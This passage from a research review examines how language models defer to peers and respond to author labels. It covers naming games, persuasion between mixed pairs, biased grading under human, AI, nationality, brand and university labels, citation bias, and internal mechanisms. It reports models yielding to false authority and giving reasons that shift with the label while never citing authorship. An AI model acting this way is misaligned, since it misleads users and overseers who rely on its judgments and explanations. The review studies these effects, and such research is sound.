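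The explanation requires a model to have some evidence of its partner's ability, and the experiment provides almost none. The prompts never name the partner's model, and the partner gives no reasons, so GPT-3.5-turbo sees only one decimal number from GPT-4.1-nano. In the other studies in this section, a stronger model writes better arguments or has many chances to act, but here it could show its ability only by giving a better rating.

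The results don't fit the explanation either. If the models had weighed their relative ability, GPT-4.1-nano should have deferred much less than GPT-3.5-turbo under equal status, but the two rates were only 2.2 points apart. GPT-4.1-nano also deferred 33 points more often to the supposedly weaker model than to a copy of itself, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

A simpler explanation is that the deference rates may mostly reflect how often the first ratings differed. If two models give the same first rating, neither can defer, because there is nothing to move toward. Two copies of one model probably agree much more often than two different models do. This alone could produce rates around 43% for the identical pairs and around 76% for the mixed ones, with both partners at about the same rate in each case. Barkett's thesis doesn't report how often the first ratings differed, so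 this explanation remains possible.

The same possibility would explain why the junior label didn't make GPT-4.1-nano defer more in a mixed pair. If the two models disagreed in only slightly more than 77% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano was already deferring almost every time it could. Counting only the trials where the models disagreed, and measuring what share of the gap each model closed, would show whether this explanation is right.

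It is also unclear whether GPT-3.5-turbo ignored its status because of its partner's ability. The study did not pair two GPT-3.5-turbo instances, so it remains possible that the model responds little to status descriptions in general. Barkett's evidence that GPT-4.1-nano is the stronger model is that it is newer and has a longer context window and maximum output. None of this shows that it is better at judging film reviews, which Barkett expects both models to do competently.

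Deference is rational only if it tends to lead to better answers. The reviews came with positive or negative labels, so Barkett could have checked whether the second ratings were closer to the truth, but the thesis reports only the direction of the changes. The best-supported finding is that the senior role made GPT-4.1-nano more stubborn, since the same model faced the same partner and only the status text changed. We don't know whether the added stubbornness was justified.

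### Contests over a meaningless word

The naming game has no arguments or correct answers. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 24 agents repeatedly choose between a few made-up five-letter strings. In each interaction, a random speaker says one string to a random listener, which adds it to its memory and drops the oldest entry. The agents eventually all say the same string.

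To find out which model has the most influence, the researchers mixed models of different sizes and filled each agent's memory with its own model's string before the start. With three models from one family, the group settled most often on the strongest model's string in all seven families tested, and least often on the weakest model's. The strongest model was the one with the best benchmark scores and, among open-weight models, also the largest.

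When two models had 12 agents each, the larger model won 67% of the contests between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, 81% between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 67% in the Gemma 4 family and 83% in the Qwen 3.5 family. Chance is 50%, and each figure comes from 48 trials. Three models of about the same size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of their contests, close to the one-third expected by chance.

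The prompt states only that both players are choosing a label for the same object and that the memory holds labels from "previous interactions with partners". It doesn't name any model or specify which partner supplied which string, so the agents had no way to identify the strings that came from the stronger model. Deference to a stronger peer therefore can't explain the result.

Minegishi and colleagues explain it by how each model reads its own memory. Suppose a share m of an agent's memory holds one of two strings. They model the probability that the agent says that string as

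x = m + w · m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

The fitted strength w measures how far the model exaggerates the majority in its memory. At w = 0, an agent says each string in proportion to its share of the agent's memory. At higher values, it says the majority string more often than that, so a few contrary messages barely change what it says. The table uses the fitted values to calculate how often each model would say a string that fills 60% of its memory, ignoring a small separate tendency to repeat the last string heard.

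| Family | Largest model | Middle model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 74% | 69% | 64% |

In the Gemma family, the largest and smallest models are 5 points apart on this measure, yet the largest won 78% of the three-way contests. A small difference in steadiness probably adds up over the hundreds of messages it takes to reach agreement. Longer memories also helped the larger model in the open-weight families. Qwen 2.5 32B beat the 14B version in 56% of contests when agents remembered 6 strings and in 92% when they remembered 40.

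The larger model's influence comes more from persistence than from persuasion. It changes its string less readily, and the smaller models drift toward whichever string they see repeatedly. Barkett's senior expert and Choi and colleagues' titled agents also gained influence by keeping their positions, but in those studies the prompt had given them a reason to.

The account has weak points, some of which the paper lists. The researchers estimated w from the same games whose outcomes it is supposed to explain, so the match shows consistency but isn't a prediction. For the models available only through an interface, the same estimate failed to separate the large model from the middle one. The link to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, is a conjecture. The researchers also didn't test tasks with a correct answer, where a peer's message can carry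 evidence.

### Explained answers in mixed pairs

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on three yes/no tasks in which a message can be right or wrong: detecting sarcasm, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. One model, the judge, labels a text and explains its choice. It then sees a peer's opposite label and explanation, and decides again. The researchers repeated each round ten times and measured how much the probability of choosing the peer's label rose. A score of 0 means the peer had no effect, and 1 means the judge always switched. They counted shifts away from the peer's label separately, as backfiring.

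Judges were easy to persuade, with scores above 0.5 in most pairings. The larger model in each family was the more persuasive peer on average, but most of this advantage came from pairs in which the judge and the peer ran on the same model. In mixed pairs from the Gemma and Llama families, the smaller model was at least as persuasive as the larger one. Qwen was the only family in which the smaller model persuaded the larger one poorly.

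Pairs of identical models are a poor basis for comparing model sizes, because a judge and a peer running on the same model can disagree only about texts that the model labels inconsistently over its ten attempts. For the six models in the size comparison, that was between 0.4% and 14.2% of the sarcasm texts, so the scores for identical pairs come from a small and unusual set of texts that differs for each model. The mixed pairs better show what happens when a large model and a small one work together.

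Smaller peers did cause stronger backfiring, perhaps because a judge that reads a poor justification becomes surer of its own answer. But most of the variation in influence came from the judge. Across models and tasks, how easily a model gave way varied about twice as much as how persuasive it was (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10). Gemma 27B was the easiest judge to move, even though, according to the paper, it gave the same label every time to 99.95% of the sarcasm texts when it worked alone.

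It is less clear here than in the naming game whether the judges knew which model they faced. The paper's formula for the judge's second decision includes the text, the judge's own label and explanation, and the peer's label and explanation, but not the peer's name or size. If the prompts follow the formula, the influence scores measure the effect of what the peer wrote, as in Ko and colleagues' test.

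Three further checks, all on the sarcasm task, partly support that reading. In the first, the researchers swapped the two label-and-explanation pairs, so that each judge saw the peer's answer as its own earlier one and its own answer as the peer's. Both Llama 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave more weight to the answer that gpt-oss-20b had written, whether it was presented as their own or as the peer's. So the content mattered more than the role it was given, although this check covers only one pair of models.

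In the second check, they removed the explanations and left only the labels. Llama 70B became slightly harder for Qwen 72B to move (0.53 to 0.45), but Qwen became much easier for Llama to move (0.13 to 0.53), so better arguments don't fully explain the peers' influence. Qwen's own explanation had been helping it keep its answer. In the third check, they hid the judge's earlier answer. Qwen's score rose further, to 0.76, and Llama's did not change. This agrees with the result of Kumaran and colleagues, whose model was far more likely to change an answer it couldn't see.

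### Reconciling the two results on size

The naming game and the paired judgments seem to disagree about whether larger models lead because they measure different things. The naming game measures which model wins after hundreds of messages, so a slight advantage has time to grow, whereas Laustsen and colleagues measure a single exchange. The peers in their study also give reasons, and a small model's reasons can be good enough to persuade. In the naming game, the models differ only in how steadily they repeat themselves.

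The two experiments share one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and their results agree for the Qwen 2.5 family. In the naming game, the larger Qwen 2.5 models beat the smaller ones. In the paired judgments, the 7B model was weak at persuading the 72B model. Ko and colleagues found that the 14B version did more damage than the 7B one, whichever of the two was the representative. The claim that larger models have more influence is therefore fairly well supported for Qwen 2.5, but it would be unwise to assume the same of other families without testing them.

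*Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* reports similarly mixed results for multi-turn discussions. Smaller models deferred to larger ones most of the time, but larger models deferred to smaller ones more often under a change the paper calls answer rotation. The paper concludes that deference may not depend only on which model is speaking.

### Changing only the name

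None of these results shows the effect of a model's name, because Ko and colleagues, Barkett, and Minegishi and colleagues left names out of their prompts, and Laustsen and colleagues apparently did too. Testing that effect requires the cells of the opening equation that these designs lack, especially the ones with a false name.

The simplest experiment would reuse Tang and Lin's answer-only test but replace the expert label with a strong model's name in one condition and a weak model's name in the other. Any difference in reversals between the two conditions would come from the name. A second stage would add arguments written by a strong model and by a weak one, and show each argument under both names. This would compare the effect of the name with the effect of the text on the same questions.

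A few details would decide whether the results meant anything:

- The peer should be right on half of the questions under every name, as in Bajaj and Tiganj's design, so that the test can show whether a respected name makes a model better at accepting corrections.
- The receiving model must know the names. A model can't have learned about another model released after its training data ends, so the experimenter should ask separately which of the two is stronger. Zhang, Jiang and Lu did the same for track records.
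- A stated size, such as "a model with 70 billion parameters", avoids that problem and should be a separate condition. It tests whether claimed ability matters without the reputation of a particular company.
- The sample must be large. When both sources gave the same argument, the effect of Tang and Lin's expert label was too small to detect in any single newer model.

The names would also have to come from several families, because a name identifies a model's family as well as its ability. Soffer and colleagues ran a similar test, labelling peers as GPT models or as members of the receiving model's own family. The receiving models were open-weight and many were small, so GPT was probably the stronger name for most of them. If a strong name worked like an expert title, the GPT label should have raised conformity above the unlabelled rate, but conformity fell to roughly half that rate.

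That result may depend on the prompt, which told each model which family it belonged to. It still shows that a name can lower a peer's influence even when it belongs to a more capable system. Experiments on grading also swap the name of a text's author, but they don't measure deference. A clean test of deference would run with and without a sentence about the receiving model's own identity. It would also pair each receiving model with a stronger and a weaker model from its own family, and a stronger and a weaker model from another family. With only two names, if the stronger model were also the one from the same family, a preference for that family would look the same as a preference for strong models.

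## Author labels on text that a model grades

In most of the experiments so far, a model reads a peer's answer and decides whether to give up its own. When the peer supplies only a letter or a "yes", the model has little information besides the label. Grading is a useful second test because the prompt contains the whole text being judged and no peer answer to adopt. If the grade changes when only the author's name changes, the label has affected the judgment even though the model could read the full text.

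A story or a blog post has no correct grade, so these experiments can show that a label changed a judgment, but rarely that it made the judgment worse. The break-even ratio is therefore no help here. Most of the experiments have a model grade the same text with no author named, with its true author and with a false one.

### Human and AI labels on the same passages

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each from a plain account of the story and a one-line instruction. Evaluators saw the two versions side by side and chose the one that better matched the named style. The versions had no author labels, correct labels, or swapped labels, which credited GPT-4's text to Queneau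 and Queneau's to GPT-4.

In the first study, 556 people and 13 language models made these choices. In the second, 14 models wrote their own versions, and 14 models judged all of them against Queneau's. The table shows the percentage of the time that evaluators chose the AI-written version.

| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
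| 556 people | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| 13 models, text by GPT-4 | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |
| 14 models, text by 14 models | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 | 25.8 |

Without labels, the 13 models chose GPT-4's versions and Queneau's about equally often. Correct labels cut GPT-4's share by about 20 points, and swapped labels raised it by about 15. Both labels in a pair always change together, so the design can't separate a bonus for human authors from a penalty for AI. The test is also very sensitive, because even a slight preference for one label can decide a forced choice between two texts of similar appeal.

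The labels affected all 13 models more than they affected people. The effect size, measured by Cohen's h (the difference between two proportions on a transformed scale), was 0.28 for people and ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The original labels were not evenly matched, since one named Queneau, a celebrated writer, and the other said "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on models, using the labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and then "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The effect was about as large both times, so Queneau's reputation can't be the main cause. Only models took part in these repeats, so the comparison with human readers still depends on the original labels.

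One of the 30 styles is the lipogram, which leaves out a chosen letter, here e, so anyone can check whether a text follows the rule. The translation of Queneau's lipogram never uses e, while GPT-4's contains it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's faulty version in 11 of 38 runs when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when it carried the human label. People chose it less often under the human label, 6 of 33 times compared with 12 of 31 under the correct one. The counts are small, but this is the clearest case in the study of a label leading models to a worse choice.

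### Reasons that change with the label

The models in the second study also wrote a short reason after each choice. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of reasons in which the same model compared the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. Some of those changes must be chance, as with drift, but chance changes should go toward the human label as often as away from it. The net movement toward the human label was 25.8 points, so chance accounts for at most about 7 of the 32.5 points.

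The models' reasons changed with the labels as well. Judging the Cockney exercise, Mistral Medium 3 described GPT-4's version as "standard English with occasional slang" when the label was correct, and as "more natural and less forced" when the label said a human had written it. Arguments about following the rules, choice of vocabulary or fit with the genre switched from supporting one text to supporting the other in roughly three of every ten comparable pairs. Arguments about clarity switched in only 9%. When an argument switched, it moved to the text with the human label 85% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of argument. Haverals and Martin caution that the models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not show how the models chose.

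Model judges also tend not to mention the author label when they explain their verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges favoured expert authors most, followed by human, language-model and unknown authors, but did not cite authorship as a reason. A developer who checks the explanations for bias would therefore probably miss it.

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of simple explanations of everyday questions. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when the prompt credited that answer to a human expert and gave no useful information about the second answer's author, and 44% when the labels were swapped. "Human" and "LLM" labels shifted its choices by only 4 percentage points on the same task, but by 16 on stories. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shifts were 6 and 22 points. The effect may be larger for stories because they give a judge less to check, or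 because the models have learned that human authorship matters more in fiction.

### Nationality and expected opinions

*Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that used opinions instead of literature. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, including vaccination, health care and the war in Ukraine. The same four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving 192,000 assessments. The conditions differed only in the stated source: none, a person, a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

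When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence that the models share a broad outlook rather than reflecting rival national ideologies. It also means that any of the models would endorse most of the statements, and that a label could lower a rating much further than it could raise it.

Crediting a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell by 6.2 points across all topics and 24.4 points on international politics for DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed. On the political topics, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 points for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not significant.

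In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and at 0% when it came from "a person from China". It explained the 0% by saying that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle, which it expected a Chinese author to hold. Germani and Spitale argue that the models score a text against the view they expect of its source. Here the model seems to be judging whether such a person would say this, rather than treating the label as a sign of low reliability.

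The pattern across topics supports them. Scores did not visibly drop for Chinese authors on environmental topics, and DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were credited to Chinese authors. American authors could lose points in the same way. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of publicly funded universal health care at 95% from "a person" and at 0% from "a person from the USA", because it did not match the American system. Whatever the cause, the authors most likely to lose points are those who disagree with their own government. The evidence about the reasoning is less secure than the scores because it comes from a handful of examples.

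The same study is weak evidence that models generally prefer humans over AI. The University of Zurich's press release about the paper, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, quotes Spitale on "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". Compared with no source, the label "LLM" lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2. Those three models also gave slightly lower ratings when the source was "a person", while o3-mini gave slightly higher ratings with either label. These differences are tiny compared with the 34 points in the literary test. Ratings were close to the top of the scale, and each statement appeared alone, so the judge never saw a human label beside an AI one.

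### Model names and "your own" work

Naming particular models can move grades much further. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post of about 200 words for ten titles. All three models then voted for the best post under each title, with the posts unlabelled, labelled with the true names, and labelled with two arrangements of false names. The table shows the percentage of its votes that each model gave to its own posts. A judge with no preference would give its own posts a third.

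| Judge, voting on its own posts | No names | Its own name | A rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0 | 44.7 | 25.8 as Gemini |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3 | 11.3 | 51.4 as Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 18.5 as Gemini, 54.2 as ChatGPT |

Labeling a post "Gemini" reduced its votes from every judge, including Gemini. Claude's votes for its own posts fell from 60.0% to 18.5% when their label changed from "Claude" to "Gemini". The "Claude" label helped posts the most. Labels changed separate ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12 points, and informativeness changed the most.

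In one of the false arrangements, Gemini gave 51.4% of its votes to posts labelled as Claude's, and Claude gave 54.2% to posts labelled as ChatGPT's. In both cases the judge had written the posts itself. Saraf and colleagues say that judges in this arrangement favoured the posts they believed to be their own, but a preference for their own style, together with a shared bias against the name "Gemini", fits the table better than a preference for their own names does.

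These results come from 30 posts and three judges. The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't say how many votes each percentage is based on. Because it includes only one model from each company, it can't separate the effect of a company's reputation from that of a particular model.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, also point out that a real name indicates both whether the text is the judge's own and how good the named model is supposed to be, so they removed the names. To keep judges from being swayed by their own prose style, they replaced written text with sets of 20 story elements that ten models had chosen from a fixed list of 200. Without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own sets after the analysis controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge. This analysis excluded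 two judges whose ratings varied too little, with at least 81% of them on two neighbouring scores.

Chae and colleagues then showed each judge sets that it had rated about equally, labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". On a scale from 1 to 7, sets labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on average, whichever model had really chosen them. All ten judges favoured that label. One of them was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model in the same family as the one that marked down work under its own name in the blog test. So a model may favour work described as its own and still penalise work that carries its brand name, although the tasks and versions differ too much to be sure.

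### A university's name on a manuscript

An author's affiliation is weaker evidence about a text than the author's name, but reviewers often see the affiliation. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers that the journal PNAS had published in early 2025. Each paper carried one of 40 invented author names and one of four real universities. The prestigious universities were Harvard and Stanford, and their less prestigious counterparts in the same states were Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus. At first GPT-4o-mini could name the people who wrote six of the ten papers, so the researchers reworked the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

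Across 402,500 responses, the editor's quality scores were about 1.0% lower for papers labeled with less prestigious universities, and the reviewer's were about 0.6% lower. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of these papers, compared with 6.7% of the others, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.045). Women also did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and this difference remained significant after correction.

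The paper gives more prominence to the effect of showing any author, from any university. This lowered the reviewer's rate of recommending rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. But the comparison uses only 500 anonymous responses, against 80,000 with a named author, so the difference amounts to eight or nine rejections. The much smaller effect of prestige is estimated from far more data.

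Howell and colleagues reject the idea that weighing prestige might be reasonable, because the manuscript is identical under every name. This shows that the difference in scores doesn't come from the manuscript, but not that a reviewer who sees only one version should ignore the affiliation. A manuscript can't prove that its authors ran the experiments as described, and a laboratory's record may be evidence of whether they did. That could in principle justify a 1% adjustment, but not the choice of the faulty lipogram, because everything the judge needed was on the page.

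The study covers one model and ten strong, published papers. Howell and colleagues expect the prestige penalty to be larger for weaker submissions, where a small difference in score is more likely to change the decision, but they haven't tested that.

### Citing labelled documents

Citations of retrieved documents can be checked in a way that literary judgments can't, because only one document contains the answer. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 answered questions from retrieved documents and cited the ones they used. The researchers ran every question with the documents correctly tagged as written by a human or a language model, with the tags reversed, and with no tags. Llama 3 produced the machine-written documents by closely rewording the originals, so they contained the same facts.

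The next table gives citation precision, the percentage of cited documents that contained the answer, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset. In every labelled run, the useful document had one tag and all the others had the opposite tag.

| Model | Who really wrote the useful document | No tags | Useful document tagged human | Useful document tagged LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Human | 51.0 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
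| Mistral | LLM | 47.6 | 52.7 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3 | Human | 53.5 | 59.9 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3 | LLM | 49.2 | 57.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4 | Human | 64.1 | 66.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4 | LLM | 63.3 | 65.9 | 59.7 |

Putting the human tag on the useful document raised precision above the untagged level in every row, and putting the LLM tag on it lowered precision. Both tags would have raised precision if they had merely drawn attention to the one document labeled differently. The gap between the tags was 9 to 15 points for Mistral and Llama 3, and about 6 for GPT-4. The tags mostly affected which documents the models credited, since the share of correct answers differed by less than 3 points between the two taggings.

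### When nobody says who wrote the text

These results seem to conflict with a well-known finding that models prefer text written by other models. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave models two descriptions of the same product, one from a human seller and one from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked which product to recommend. They did the same with scientific abstracts and showed every pair in both orders. The prompts did not identify who wrote each text. GPT-4 chose the product with its own description 88% of the time, and Mixtral-8x22B chose the one with the model-written description 95% of the time. Research assistants who saw the same pairs, also without labels, mostly preferred the human descriptions.

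The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a model's preference for the prose carries over to the product. They included human judges to test another explanation, that the AI writes better advertisements. The judges' preferences count against that explanation for products. The evidence against it is weaker for abstracts, where the judges also chose GPT-4's version 60% of the time, a result Laurito and colleagues call inconclusive.

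The version that PNAS published in 2025 added film summaries and had five models both write and choose. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the published data to test whether each model favoured its own writing. Every model chose the products that GPT-4 had described 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text averaged 1.9 points and was not significant. The design would probably have detected anything above about 3.4 points, so the models mostly share a taste for AI prose and don't favour their own. Many choices also depended on which text came first. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this pulls the percentages toward 50 and may hide part of the preference.

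The two sets of findings point in opposite directions but are compatible, because Laurito and colleagues measured the effect of style and the label experiments measured the effect of a statement about authorship. A preference for human labels can't explain why models choose unlabeled AI text, though the retrieval paper offers it as a competing explanation for earlier findings that models prefer AI-written text.

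AI prose does not win every comparison, either. With no labels, the 13 judges in the literary experiment were evenly split between GPT-4 and Queneau, whose writing is harder to beat than the average product listing. In the retrieval runs without tags, all three models cited slightly more accurately when a human had written the useful document.

Hiding the author therefore removes the bias from the label but leaves the bias from style. If a model screened unlabeled product listings, some written by people and some by AI, the AI listings would probably have an advantage because of their style. Accurate labels might remove that advantage or put the AI listings behind. The experiments don't show which, because they used different texts, models and questions, so their percentages can't simply be added. A direct test would repeat the product comparison with true, false and missing author labels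 on the same pairs.

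## Where label sensitivity arises in the network and in training

In the experiments so far, researchers change a label and record how the model's output changes. With open-weight models, they can also read and alter the intermediate values a model computes, to study where in the network a label takes effect. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Researchers can compare these to study when the model came to respond to the label.

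### Endorsers of rising expertise

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. A line after the question attributed an answer to someone at one of four levels of expertise, such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." For algebra questions, the endorser was a high-school student, an undergraduate, a graduate student or a professor. For medical questions, the levels ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician, and legal questions used a similar scale. Each persona endorsed the right answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another, and a ninth prompt had no endorsement.

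The table shows how a wrong endorsement changed accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Model | Accuracy with no endorsement | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Board-certified physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (reasoning) | 54.3% | −1.9 | −3.3 | −9.3 | −35.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think (reasoning) | 27.7% | −7.4 | −11.7 | −18.1 | −18.5 |
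| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (reasoning) | 25.7% | +22.0 | +14.1 | +9.9 | −17.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.3% | +2.4 | −0.6 | −3.8 | −22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.3% | +18.1 | +15.2 | +9.4 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.3% | +4.2 | +3.7 | +3.1 | −4.5 |

Accuracy falls with every step up the ladder in all six models. In five of them, the largest drop comes at the last step, the full professional title, so the response looks more like a jump than a smooth gradient.

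The accuracy gains are odd, because a wrong hint should not help. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy rose from 25.7% to 47.7% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. If the model had ruled out the student's choice and guessed among the three remaining options, it would have reached only 33%. The added line must therefore have changed how the model answered in some other way, perhaps by making it more likely to commit to a letter. This makes the comparison with the no-endorsement prompt unreliable. The comparison between personas is much more reliable, since those prompts differ only in the title. The physician's wrong answer lowered accuracy by between 8.7 points (Llama) and 39.4 points (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) more than the first-year student's did.

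Correct endorsements from senior sources helped about as much as wrong ones hurt. A physician's correct endorsement raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 38.1 points, so on these figures a physician's endorsements would help on balance if the physician were right about half the time. A first-year student's correct endorsement lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, as if the model treated the student's support as evidence against the answer. DeepSeek-R1's confidence in its answers also rose when a physician endorsed a wrong answer and fell when a first-year student did.

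Mammen and colleagues read each model's probabilities for the answer letters directly and did not let it write anything, so the four reasoning models answered without reasoning. They conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as the others despite their long chains of thought, but their result shows only that training a model to reason doesn't remove the response to titles. The experiment didn't test whether reasoning would reduce that response, as it did in Soffer and colleagues' experiment.

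The same shortcut weakens the paper's observation that models changed their answers most often in algebra, supposedly the most objective subject. Without room to calculate, the 11 models answered only 18% to 36% of the algebra questions correctly, and a model that is nearly guessing has little reason to keep its answer.

### A direction for expertise

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers can look for a direction in this list, meaning a pattern of change that is associated with some property of the text, and add or subtract it while the model runs.

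To find a direction for expertise, Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers to about 30 questions per field in four styles that matched the four personas. For example, the expert-style answer about gene editing calls CRISPR-Cas9 "a genome-editing technology derived from the bacterial immune system", while the low-authority version compares it to find-and-replace in a Word document. No prompt named a persona. At each layer they then computed

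expertise direction = mean state for expert-style answers − mean state for novice-style answers

They subtracted this direction while models answered questions in which a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer. On MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, accuracy moved back toward its level without the endorsement. The subtraction tended to work best in the middle third of the layers. The paper also reports, without giving figures, that adding the direction made low-ranked personas more persuasive.

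The direction was derived from writing style, but subtracting it also changed the model's response to a bare title. This suggests that the model represents "sounds like an expert" and "is called an expert" in overlapping ways, which is the paper's most interesting result. However, the expert and novice answers also differ in formality and technical vocabulary, and the paper reports no control with a random direction of the same size, so part of the recovery could come from any disturbance of that size. The paper also doesn't report what subtraction does when the physician is right. If the model then ignores good advice too, the intervention makes it less responsive to advice without making it better at telling good advice from bad.

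A user's claim of expertise appears to work differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a wrong opinion before each question in the user's own voice, for example "I believe the right answer is B". Seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The rate was nearly the same whether users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, differing by at most 4.4 points for any model. In the two models whose internal states the researchers examined, the states for the three levels largely overlapped.

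Both studies include an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, so model choice alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. The user's opinion was already so influential that adding a title may have made little difference. The titles may also have matched the questions poorly, since the published example uses a professor of computer science, while the questions covered 57 subjects. Mammen and colleagues always matched the persona to the field.

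### Attention and trust

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of the prompt a model attends to. They used 150 health questions, each with one answer from human professionals and one from GPT-4o, and correctly labelled every answer as human-authored or AI-generated. Forty people and eight language models rated their trust in the answers on a five-point scale.

People gave an average of 3.80 to answers with the human label and 3.67 to answers with the AI label. The real author had a larger effect in the opposite direction, with averages of 3.85 for GPT-4o's answers and 3.62 for the professionals'. All eight models also preferred both the human label and the AI's writing. The same two preferences appeared in the grading experiments. Label effects may depend on the task, though, since *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues biased people more than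 models when both judged fallacies.

In eye-tracking recordings, the human participants looked at the label more often when it said "human", and at the answer more often when the label said "AI". This fits the idea that people check less when they trust the label.

For the comparison with models, Sun and colleagues used attention weights. When a model computes its next token (a word or piece of a word), each attention head, a unit that moves information between positions, spreads a fixed total of weight over the earlier tokens. The researchers measured the average weight per token on the label and on the answer, using the last layer at the moment of rating. In all six open-weight models they examined, the label received more weight per token than the answer, and the difference was larger for the human label. The models' probabilities over the five scores were also more spread out under the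 AI label, so their ratings were less certain.

Attention per token can mislead when one text is much shorter than the other. Suppose a label of 10 tokens receives 5% of the weight and an answer of 200 tokens receives 40%. The label gets 2.5 times as much per token, although the answer gets eight times as much in total. Attention in the last layer can also mislead, because earlier layers may already have gathered the answer's content into a few positions. An attention weight shows how strongly a head reads from a position, but not what information it takes or whether that information changes the output.

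The study included a third label as a control, the meaningless placeholder "[TAG]". It often drew the most attention of the three, yet ratings under it were close to those under the human label. The AI label drew less attention than the human label but moved ratings further from the placeholder's. So attention to a label does not predict how much the label changes the rating, and the AI label seems to lower trust rather than the human label raising it.

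Sun and colleagues describe their internal measures as correlates, not causes, and suggest removing label tokens or moving the label as better tests. A causal claim needs an intervention like these, or like subtracting the expertise direction.

### Juries with and without names

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, intervened more systematically, on a model under pressure from a group. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's preferences between its answers.) Their main subject was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly with over 80% probability when alone. Three other small models had each written an argument for the same wrong answer. The researchers put these arguments into the prompt in several ways:

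- The named jury says that other AI models answered the question, and gives each model's name, its choice of answer and its argument. It ends by saying that all three models agree.
- The anonymous perspectives contain the same arguments under the headings "Perspective 1" to "Perspective 3", with no closing line.
- The anonymous jury adds a closing line saying that all three perspectives agree on the answer.

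They call the share of questions on which the model gives way its yield. They measured it by checking whether the model's internal state at layer 25 of 32 was closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to the typical state for the right one. The prompt ended with the start of a sentence that forced the model to name a letter, so the figures may not match what the model would write freely.

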